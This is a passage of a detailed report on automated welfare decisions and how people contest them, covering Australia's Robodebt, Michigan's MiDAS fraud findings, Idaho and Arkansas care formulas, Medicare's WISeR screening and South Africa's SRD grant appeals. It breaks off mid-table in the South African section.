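The word "confirm" misled many people. The tax office's annual figure was generally correct, so an honest person would confirm it, and the software would then average it. Mr S, a casual security guard in one of Glenn's case studies, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online and got a debt of 3,777 dollars, which the department later reduced to zero. Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter from a Senate committee's 2017 report on the scheme, includes evidence from a network of welfare rights lawyers that other people saw the correct figure and decided they did not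 need to reply.

The helpline already existed. In 2015–16, when staff still assessed the cases by hand, the department's letter gave the helpline number and asked people to call. The separate letter for people with a recorded vulnerability, such as a mental illness, also gave a phone number. Everyone else could find the helpline number in the debt notice, after the software had calculated the debt.

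At a briefing on 6 January 2017, the Ombudsman's office recommended adding the number to the letter. Two weeks later it appeared in bold halfway down the first page, but the department moved it to the second page in the February redesign. Glenn asked the department to move it back to the first page and to explain in the letter what averaging was and how to get more time.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, do not explain why the department left the helpline number out of its letters. Officials told the Senate committee that they wanted people to use the online system first and then call the helpline, where the experts were. This is consistent with a deliberate omission but does not prove one. Haste is another possible explanation. Scott Britton, a manager who worked on the system, told Australia's anti-corruption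 investigators that it went live in September 2016, while he was on leave, with many known faults. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that problems found in the pilot included the design and reach of its communications.

### Trying to reach someone

The department told the Senate committee that about 5,000 people never got the first letter because their addresses were out of date. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, estimated that more than 6,500 people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

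Sending letters online also caused problems. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms G had set up a myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and Centrelink sent its letters there. She told the department that she got the debt notice a few days before giving birth and could not deal with it for five weeks because her baby was ill in hospital. When she supplied payslips, the department cut the debt from 2,914 dollars to 610.

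Officials blamed much of the trouble on people who did not "engage", but their own evidence suggests that not responding was a poor reason to conclude that someone owed money. In another part of the benefits system, the department had raised debts against about 65,000 people who did not update their details after reminders. It later reduced about 21,000 of these debts, nearly a third, to zero.

People who received the letter and wanted to talk to someone often called Centrelink's general lines. One caller described dialling a number 16 times in an hour, then waiting 3 hours and 12 minutes on another. The department told the Senate committee that the average wait on the compliance helpline between July 2016 and January 2017 was 40 seconds. This probably understates how long people waited, because most did not have the helpline's number. The campaign group IsCentrelinkDown also objected that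 the department restarted its count of the waiting time whenever it transferred a call. When the group tested a number from the letters, 27% of its calls went unanswered.

Visiting an office was often no better. The department had told its service staff to direct people to the online system, and the staff's union said they had to send people away even when they saw errors they could have fixed quickly. The department argued that few of the staff in its 350 offices knew this specialised work. A deaf woman told the committee that her local office had asked her to phone and then pressed her support worker to make the call for her.

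Even helpline staff could not always explain a debt. In December 2016 Mr J, another of Glenn's complainants, spent 47 minutes on a call before a staff member told him that his debt looked like a mistake and he did not need to do anything. He rang the helpline later that day to make sure, but still had no clear answer after 20 minutes. Two days later he received a demand for $92. The department cancelled the debt after he gave his earnings over the phone, but refused him compensation, while admitting that its staff had a "knowledge gap". One reason for such gaps, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, was that the department had hired short-term staff without the necessary expertise to cope with the demand.

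### Proving what you earned six years ago

The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to work out what they had earned in each fortnight six years earlier. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and when the scheme began, the department's own website told people to keep employment records for six months. Glenn thought 21 days was not always a fair time to find such old evidence, especially for people whose former employers had closed or would not help. People could ask for extensions, but the process was unclear.

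Some staff made this harder by insisting on payslips, although the department had always accepted bank statements when nothing else was available. For example, Ms H's tax record showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11, but she had left in November 2010, and the software produced a debt of 5,875 dollars. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, and an officer told her that without them there was nothing she could do.

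Centrelink already knew when Ms H had left her job, because it had confirmed the date with her employer in December 2010. After at least one failed reassessment, a demand from a debt collector and several more contacts with Centrelink, her debt was reduced to zero in January 2017.

Glenn recommended that staff check the department's records when someone had stopped working for an employer. He also recommended that the department resume using its legal powers to get evidence from employers and banks when a person had made a genuine effort to get it and failed. These two recommendations did more than his others to reduce the use of averaging.

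### The argument over the 20% figure

About 20% of people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy. Critics called this the scheme's error rate. Glenn refused to use the term because the first letter was a query, not a claim that the person owed a debt. The rate was similar under the manual process, ranging from 17% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10.

Glenn was right about what the figure measured, but it did not show that the other 80% of cases were correct. The 80% included people who never replied and got a false debt, and people who confirmed the annual figure without knowing that the software would average it. Under the manual process, officers had normally tried to get payslips or payroll records before raising a debt. The new system could therefore produce many more false debts than the old one, even if the 20% figure was the same for both.

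There was also reason to expect the figure to rise, because the department had previously investigated only the discrepancies most likely to be real overpayments and was now working through the rest. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that more of these might turn out not to be debts. In a 2015 pilot, where staff handled the cases, about 30% ended without a debt. If the share of people who owed nothing had risen while the department still cleared only 20%, it must have given debts to some people who owed nothing.

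The department had not modelled how often averaging made a debt too high or too low, so nobody knew how many debts were wrong. Glenn suggested testing a large sample. He also listed five complainants whose debts fell from a total of about 16,200 dollars to about 1,200 after reassessment. These cases show that the debts could be badly wrong, although people who complain to an Ombudsman are not typical.

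The department could learn little from appeals about the size of the problem. About 2% of the people in the pilot appealed, which was below the usual rate. By the time the department wrote its report on the pilot, officers had finished eight of those appeals and changed the debt in seven. Most of the changes were small, and eight cases are too few for a reliable overturn rate.

### Better letters for an unlawful debt

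Glenn's investigation helped people. The department listed the helpline in its letters, allowed more time, accepted bank statements in the online form and sent more cases to staff. It also promised to pause recovery during an internal review. But Glenn accepted averaging as a way to fill gaps in a person's income records. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and he wanted the letters to warn people that averaging might be less accurate if their income varied.

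In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay the money it had collected.

A clear letter with a phone number helps people who can still find evidence of their earnings. People who have lost their payslips, or are too ill to call, still end up with an averaged debt, and the improved letters could not make that debt lawful, even with a clearer warning about averaging. If a type of decision has no legal basis, the public body has to stop making such decisions and correct the old cases, including those that nobody challenged.

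Glenn's conclusions also depended on what officials told him. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The department later handed over the advice but falsely said it concerned a different proposal.

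The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, for misleading officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four others, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister at the time. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

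Officials also tried to shape the Ombudsman's report. One wrote in an email that the chance to comment on it was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). The minister Alan Tudge later cited the finished report to defend the scheme. Louise Macleod, who worked on the investigation, told the Royal Commission that the Department of Human Services had withheld documents and had not taken part in good faith, according to The New Daily (2023).

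Appeals to a tribunal did not stop the scheme at this stage either. In June 2016 the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal upheld an averaged debt because the claimant had no evidence of what he had earned in each fortnight. In November, before a second hearing in what appears to be the same case, the department's lawyers recommended waiving the whole 2,495-dollar debt. They pointed out that fighting the case would cost more than the debt, and that the hearing might raise the question of how the department calculated such debts. Settling gave the claimant everything he had asked for, but it also kept the tribunal from examining a method the department was using on thousands of other people.

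The department had also ignored a legal warning about the recovery fee. In June 2016, one of its lawyers advised that automatically adding the fee when someone did not reply would not satisfy the law, which exempted people with a reasonable excuse. The scheme still added it automatically. The first letters mentioned the fee but not the exemption. The department added the exemption to those letters in August 2016 but left it out of the reminders and debt notices. After the Ombudsman's office raised concerns, the department stopped charging the fee automatically to people who responded.

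### What the Royal Commission recommended

Several of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's recommendations deal with how people reach the agency and dispute a debt:

- Services Australia, the department's successor, should let people contact it online, by phone or in person, and explain its processes in plain language.
- Vulnerable people should have more face-to-face help, and the government should consider a national phone line for the advocates who assist them.
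- People should have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery, and recovery should generally stop during a dispute.
- Anyone affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, and departments should publish plain explanations of how their systems work.

Other recommendations would help to expose an unlawful rule. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raised important legal questions, and the tribunal to publish its decisions in such cases. It also called for officials to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It proposed restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover debts, so that people would not have to disprove very old ones.

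The Australian Government's *Government Response* followed in November 2023. Services Australia reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only "in principle". The Royal Commission's list also has an unnumbered 57th entry, which would end a freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had carried out the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman by 2026. The wider rules for automated decisions were still to come, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that the Attorney-General would lead work on them.

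Compensation has taken even longer. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the government would soon introduce a law exempting payments to about 125,000 victims from tax. The law would also stop Centrelink from counting the compensation as income when it works out their benefits.

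## American benefit notices in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas later used software to accuse people of fraud or cut their care, and the people affected went to court over what the states had told them.

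### The right to a reason and a hearing

The *Goldberg* case began in New York City. A caseworker there who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare first discussed it with them. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should stop, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send a written statement, but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

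The Supreme Court ruled that a hearing had to take place before welfare benefits were stopped, because people who depend on them may have nothing to live on while they wait. Recipients had to be able to speak to the person deciding, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they wanted one, though the hearing did not have to resemble a trial. The decision-maker had to be impartial and give reasons. Written statements were not enough, since many recipients could not write effectively or tell which points the official thought important.

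*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, reports that Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal in 2009, the day after she died.

New York had argued that stopping payments before a hearing saved money, especially as most people never objected. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It decided that the recipients' need mattered more, and that prompt hearings could keep the cost down. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the state would have to keep paying people who officials believed had deliberately cheated.

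The Court also required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" for ending the payments. It found nothing wrong with New York's notices, but the city had both written to recipients and spoken with them. When software sends the letter and nobody talks to the recipient, the letter has to contain the full explanation.

Other cases require the government to send notice by a method that someone who really wanted to reach the person would choose, and to leave reasonable time for a reply. If the government alleges misconduct, it must describe the alleged conduct. To decide what else is necessary, courts weigh what the person could lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

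The same rights apply when the reason comes from a computer. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Contestability*, describe *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), which was won by people whom Michigan had refused benefits because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for serious crimes.

### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could accuse someone of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting money from them without staff involvement. In a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, put into code.

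A case could start with an objection from a former employer, for example that the worker had quit, or with a comparison of records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread each total evenly over the 13 weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt's income averaging. Judge Alice Batchelder illustrated it in her dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later appeal in the same lawsuit. In her example, a woman claims benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would record $100 for every week from January to March, so she would seem to have been working while she claimed.

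The system reviewed six years of past claims. Many of the people it flagged had long since found work and had no reason to expect a letter about unemployment benefits.

### Eight answers, none of them "I was entitled"

MiDAS sent these people a form whose title mentioned "possible ineligibility or disqualification" but not fraud. It opened with "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim" but did not explain what the question was.

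The form asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. MiDAS ignored the answer if it was "no". The second question was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight answers to choose from. The table, based on Batchelder's account, shows what each answer led to.

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim, or reported for me | Fraud |
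| I had not been paid yet when I reported | Repayment, but no fraud |
| I reported my pay after deductions, misunderstood how to report, or thought my employer did it | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

The form had no option for people who had simply qualified for their benefits. They had to choose "Other", without knowing that it was the only answer that could avoid a finding of fraud. Someone who truthfully ticked the first box because they had needed the money could be found to have committed fraud, as could a victim of identity theft who reported that somebody else had filed the claim. MiDAS disregarded any written explanation or evidence people added unless they had also chosen "Other".

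People had ten days to reply online or 14 on paper. The agency warned on the form that it would otherwise decide on the "available information", but not that it would treat silence as fraud. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings were against people who had not replied. Failing to reply led to an averaged debt under Robodebt, but in Michigan it led to a finding that the person had lied on purpose, even though MiDAS had no means of judging intent.

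CSG, a consultancy that helped to manage the project, had given the agency better advice. It recommended giving the form a title that made clear it was about fraud, including an estimate of the possible penalty, and having an examiner check the case before any decision. The agency did none of this, and it also dropped the old form's warning about the consequences of not replying. But CSG also gave harmful advice. It proposed spreading wages over the quarter when better figures were missing, offering fewer innocent answers on the form, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

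### Notices that people did not see

After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued three notices. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person. Another, with the same title and form number, gave the fraud finding: "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits". It did not specify those actions. The third listed the money due. Patti Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had to repay $7,095 plus a penalty of four times that amount, a total of $35,475. Interest ran at 1% a month, compounded daily, which would increase an unpaid debt by about 62% in four years.

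People who had chosen electronic contact got an email that asked them to check their account on MiWAM, the agency's website, but did not mention fraud. The agency wrote to everyone else at their last known address. According to Batchelder, thousands of these letters came back undelivered and the agency did not follow them up, while many others were never mailed.

In Michelle Davison's case, the agency's overpayment notice came back undelivered in November 2014. She phoned in December with a new address. About two weeks later the agency sent a fraud finding to that address, based on her failure to answer a questionnaire it had sent to the old one. She told the court that she first learned of the debt about 18 months later, when the state took her federal tax refund.

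The evidence is less clear for some of the others. Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013 and admitted deleting the agency's emails, but someone opened her account 22 times in the year before the fraud finding. The other plaintiffs' accounts also had frequent logins, so they may have seen the forms without realising how serious these were.

A person who did read the notices had 30 days to appeal. The notices gave a phone number for more information, but state auditors found that the agency had failed to answer over 90% of the calls to it. Staff in the collections unit told callers with questions about a decision to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers. The notices also left out the right to appeal late for a good reason.

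People who reached a hearing often arrived without knowing what evidence they had to answer, because neither they nor the judge had access to MiDAS. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the judges. Batchelder writes that when some judges objected, the agency took those judges off fraud appeals.

### What the 93% figure counts

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93%, which comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings the computer made between October 2013 and early August 2015. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state overturned 20,965 of them and upheld 1,462. The Associated Press later specified that the computer alone had handled these cases.

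Judges and journalists have often credited the figure to Michigan's Auditor General. In a 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case, the District Court noted that the state had never produced such an audit and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had taken the number from news articles.

The final results were somewhat lower. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The 44% reversal rate shows that human involvement can add little protection, because staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that failing to respond meant fraud.

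A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, the state said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Other findings were reversed because they relied on averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals made by then in cases involving staff to this averaging. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of the people may have worked while claiming. The 93% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the state could not defend, which is larger than the share of people who owed nothing.

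Even so, the review is rare evidence of how many errors go unchallenged. Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The state then reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, a figure calculated from its own percentages. It promised more than $20.8 million in refunds.

### Michigan's cases in court

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and did the most to correct past decisions. In a settlement, the state agreed to stop collecting debts based on automatic fraud findings and to review those findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) described the settlement as confirming changes the agency had already made. By then the Department of Labor had found that automatic fraud findings broke federal law, and Michigan later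 banned findings based only on discrepancies detected by a computer.

Cahoo and the others wanted damages from the contractors and from individual officials. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let their main claim go ahead. The court observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the officials' attempt to blame the software.

In 2021 Judge David Lawson of the District Court ruled that the questionnaire and the fraud notice were inadequate because neither included the agency's reasons for suspecting the recipient. The overpayment notice was clear enough but came after the decision. However, he refused to hold the officials liable without a trial because it was uncertain which forms the plaintiffs had seen.

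The Sixth Circuit ended the case against the two remaining officials in 2023. Under qualified immunity, officials do not pay damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. *Goldberg* protected people from losing benefits they were still receiving. But by this stage, the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped claiming, and that the state took their money months or years after the notices, once they had had a chance to appeal. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned the forms in that situation. It called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Batchelder thought the harm was done as soon as the agency found someone guilty, and would have let a jury hear the case.

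Her view fits better with what happened to people. A right to appeal within 30 days does little for someone who never saw the accusation, or who phoned the number in the notice and got no answer. But the majority's ruling stands, and it leaves officials in the region without a clear answer on how much explanation a fraud notice must include.

The lawsuit also failed to help most of the people MiDAS had accused. The District Court would not let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, partly because it would have had to establish whether each person had received a notice.

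*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, brought against the agency itself under Michigan's constitution, went better for claimants. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In July 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, people can now claim money for violations of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. After seven years of litigation, the state settled that October, for $20 million according to The Contrarian.

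### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

The disputes in Idaho and Arkansas were about how much care disabled people could get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. An assessor recorded what each person could do and what help they needed, and a formula used the answers to set the budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people whose budgets had fallen sued the state. Their notices stated the new budget but did not explain why it was lower. They could see that the new amount would not pay for their care, but they could not tell whether the assessor had made a mistake, the state had changed the formula, or the formula undervalued something they needed. Idaho at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret, and the plaintiffs obtained it through the lawsuit.

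In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting participants from cuts that Idaho had not properly explained. The following year, a district judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. As with Robodebt, better notices alone would not have corrected the method. The judge ordered Idaho to test the formula regularly, improve its explanations and make sure that participants had someone to help them appeal.

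Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of home care a person needed. The state then switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorted people into groups based on an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Some people lost many hours although their health had not improved. Arguing with the nurse was little use, because the nurse could no longer set the hours. Even people who knew their group could not easily tell which assessment answer had put them there.

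The Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *Ledgerwood* concerned a different kind of notice, which agencies give the public before adopting a rule. By law, agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. Bellovin quotes the court's finding that the state had not given "proper notice" when it adopted the RUGs method. The court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the method on the people who had sued. They did not have to prove that their own hours were wrong, which would have been much harder. However, a state can adopt the same method again if it follows the correct procedure.

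### The states' defences

The states defended their systems in several ways, and the courts rejected most of their arguments.

| Defence | Courts' answer |
|---|---|
| Hearings before a cut cost too much (New York) | The recipient's need outweighs the cost |
| Claimants said the forms were not confusing (Michigan) | They understood the words, but not why the agency suspected them |
| People could appeal (Michigan) | Too late, according to the District Court; the Sixth Circuit found the law unclear where the appeal came before the state took any money |
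| No earlier case dealt with such software (Michigan) | New technology does not excuse officials from established duties |
| A formula is more consistent than nurses' judgement (Arkansas) | The state still had to give the public proper notice of it |
| The formula is a trade secret (Idaho) | The plaintiffs were entitled to examine it |

Cost is a reasonable objection to hearings, but not to clearer notices. If everyone MiDAS accused had appealed, Michigan would have had to handle almost 14 times as many appeals. To make its notices clearer, the agency only had to add a basic reason to a standard form, as Judge Lawson pointed out. Clearer notices might also have reduced the number of hearings by settling cases earlier.

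A formula also has the benefit of consistency, since two nurses may well disagree about the same patient. But if it leaves out a need, it does so for everyone who has that need, and people must be able to point that out.

### The 2024 workshop on contestability

In January 2024, Susan Landau, James Dempsey, Ece Kamar and Steven Bellovin brought together officials, technology companies, researchers and lawyers to discuss how people could challenge government systems. According to Lawfare, one participant, a woman with severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to dispute decisions by Idaho's Medicaid agency after it adopted a new automated assessment.

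The organisers made 17 recommendations and published them in full in their own report on the workshop. Several would have helped in the cases above:

- An agency should consult the public before it adopts a system. It should then tell each person that software played a part in their decision, and what they would have to show to change it.
- The software must not replace the legal test. If the law promises care that is medically necessary, people should be able to raise needs that the formula leaves out.
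- The agency should keep records and old versions of the system, so that it can reproduce a decision when someone challenges it.
- Contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to block a challenge.
- Before launch, the agency should test the appeal process with real cases and people from the communities affected.
- Judges who hear appeals should have training in how automated systems go wrong.

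The recommendations also cover software that only advises staff. The report gives the example of a loan officer who must reject anyone with a credit score of 580 or less, so the score determines the outcome even though the officer signs the refusal. Michigan's investigators were in much the same position when they applied the logic trees.

Other recommendations would have made less difference in Michigan. The organisers want agencies to choose technology that people can understand, but MiDAS's rules were simple and the agency didn't tell people about them. They also suggest that a high rate of challenges can reveal a faulty system, but few people appealed in Michigan, which could easily have looked like a sign that the system was working.

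The organisers wanted the federal government to turn such principles into binding standards, which would also have applied to states running federally funded programmes, including Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, began using AI to screen treatments on 1 January 2026. The scheme, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), covers certain services that doctors order in six states. Contractors check these services before treatment or before Medicare pays, and earn a share of the money their refusals save, according to The Contrarian.

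The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, announced the programme in 2025 and promised that licensed clinicians would make the final decision on any refusal, and that the contractors' pay would also depend on the quality of their work. Under the plans, a doctor or hospital could resubmit a refused request as often as necessary. A formal appeal would be possible only after they had provided the treatment and Medicare had refused to pay. A patient who wanted to appeal would therefore need a doctor willing to risk not being paid.

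*Goldberg* may not help these patients, because it dealt with stopping payments that people already received, while WISeR can refuse a treatment before it starts. The way contractors are paid gives them a reason to look for wasteful treatment, some of which can harm patients, but they also gain when they wrongly refuse a request and nobody resubmits it. Michigan's agency had a similar incentive. According to Batchelder's dissent, its operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was making fraud findings.

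## South Africa's online-only grant appeals

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. About 8 million people receive it, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. Software vets the applications. Applicants who are refused can appeal to a tribunal, but only online, and the rules do not let them add evidence.

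The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when electronic applications were one option among several. Regulations issued in April 2022 required everyone to apply online, whereas applicants for the country's other means-tested grants can still visit an office of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) and get help from staff. High Court judge Twala (2025) struck down most of these rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, but the government has appealed.

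### How the software vets applicants

To qualify, a person must have an income of no more than R624 a month. SASSA checks this every month:

1. The applicant declares their means online and answers questions, including how much money they received last month, counting gifts and donations.
2. Software looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
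3. It checks with the applicant's bank whether more than R624 came into the account that month.
4. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank check prevails.

Both sides in the court case accepted that the databases were unreliable, because the government does not update them regularly. A former student or employee can still be listed as a current one. The bank check uses more recent information but does not show what a deposit was for.

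Two staff members of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, writing in Daily Maverick, give the example of an unemployed person who collects money for an aunt's funeral. Suppose eight relatives each send her R500, and she pays it all to the undertaker. The software counts

8 × R500 = R4,000,

which is more than six times the limit, and refuses the grant for that month. Her own income was zero. The same thing can happen to someone who borrows money, or who receives a payment for a relative without a bank account. SASSA itself has described the bank check in its reports as a "blunt instrument", according to Twala.

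### Appealing a refusal

Accounts differ on how much refused applicants are told. Herman van Eeden, a lawyer for the Department of Social Development, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that applicants receive the reasons directly, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. A lawyer for an outside group argued that a "bare rejection delivered online" was not enough and that people needed reasons specific to their case. Twala's judgment does not quote a refusal message. Even if the woman in the funeral example were told the real reason, such as income above the limit, she would still have to work out which deposits had counted against her.

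An applicant who is refused a grant has 90 days to appeal. According to The Citizen, she opens an online form, enters her identity or phone number, types in a PIN sent by text message, and picks a reason from a list. The PIN goes to the number she used when she applied, so a lost or changed number could stop her from appealing. The result should arrive by text within another 90 days. Because SASSA decides each month separately, she must file a separate appeal for every month it refuses, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*. The tribunal also has a phone line and an email address for queries.

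Under the regulations, an applicant who appeals may not submit "any evidence or information which was not provided" with the application. She could not have attached a document such as an undertaker's invoice to the application either, because the form accepts only the information it asks for. The online form in Australia's Robodebt scheme had faults, but it did let people enter what they had earned in each fortnight.

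The Independent Tribunal for Social Assistance Appeals decides the case. Its members come from outside SASSA and the department, and the minister appoints them after parliamentary committees consider the candidates (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). But they work from SASSA's records, the bank checks and the income databases. Van Eeden told the court that a refused applicant can correct the relevant database, and that the tribunal then uses the databases to verify whether the person qualified.

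Repeating the check could help someone whom the student aid database wrongly lists as a student, if the record is corrected before the tribunal looks. It doesn't help the woman who collected the funeral money. Her bank record correctly shows that R4,000 arrived, but the check wrongly treats the money as her income, so the tribunal makes the same mistake when it repeats the check.

An applicant who loses the appeal has 180 days to ask the High Court for judicial review, but few people without an income could hire a lawyer to recover R370.

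### A million appeals a month

This one grant greatly increased the tribunal's workload. By the end of September 2022, the tribunal had received 3,595,147 SRD appeals for April to July, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The same reply lists 2,591 appeals about all other grants. Probably far fewer than 3.6 million people appealed, since one person could appeal for several months.

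| Period | SRD appeals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2022 | 3,595,147 | 516,442 decided so far; number upheld not given |
| 2023–24 | Roughly 10 million | About 112,000 upheld |
| 2026, according to the campaigners' lawyer | About 1 million a month | 99% refused |

The department put the 2023–24 success rate at about 2%, but if both of its figures cover the same year, the rate was about 1%.

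John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, credited better data checks and told The Citizen that most people now realised an appeal might not succeed. Jason Brickhill, the campaigners' lawyer, told the appeal court that a 99% refusal rate should be a "massive red flag". The rate alone does not show which of them is right, because a tribunal would refuse nearly every appeal if the original decisions were nearly all correct or if it reapplied the same faulty test.

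Other evidence suggests that many refusals were wrong. A 2021 report, which Twala's judgment attributes to a university research unit and a National Treasury team, estimated that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. The estimate was based partly on the unemployment data being one to two years old. It predates the April 2022 rules, so it is at best a rough guide to today's error rate. In 2026 Brickhill gave a similar figure of up to 33%, but as a share of all applicants, which would be a different and larger problem.

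Appeals correct more wrong refusals if the tribunal uses a different test from the software's. Suppose the software wrongly refuses a third of eligible people, and they all appeal. If the tribunal's test was wrong just as often, but for unrelated reasons, it would refuse a third of those appeals, leaving one in nine eligible people without the grant. If the tribunal repeated the original test on the same data, it would refuse them all again, so one in three would still go without it.

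The department argues that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month. That is a fair point about applications, but reviewing appeals is a smaller job. If a person spent five minutes on each of a million appeals a month, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, which is the monthly work of roughly 520 full-time staff. Letting applicants explain a deposit on the first form might also prevent many appeals.

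### People who cannot get online

The appeal figures leave out anyone who never managed to apply. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the campaigners' estimate that the online-only rule shuts out about 14% of eligible people because they lack internet access. If that share held for the 18.3 million people who, by the government's estimate, are the right age and have incomes below the limit, about 2.6 million people would be shut out.

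The government's lawyers told the High Court that applicants could borrow a smartphone from a friend, a relative or, in rural areas, their chief. Twala dismissed this and pointed out that some people cannot use computers and that remote areas may have no signal. By 2026 the department had installed kiosks at SASSA offices for people without devices. Brickhill replied that the kiosks were only a pilot at some offices, and that people could not walk into any office and ask for help.

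### The High Court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, began the case in 2023. They argued that the rules denied social assistance to people who have a constitutional right to it because they cannot support themselves. The minister of social development and SASSA opposed them, and the minister of finance joined the case in 2024 to defend the budget. Twala ruled on 23 January 2025.

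| Rule or practice | Government's defence | High Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
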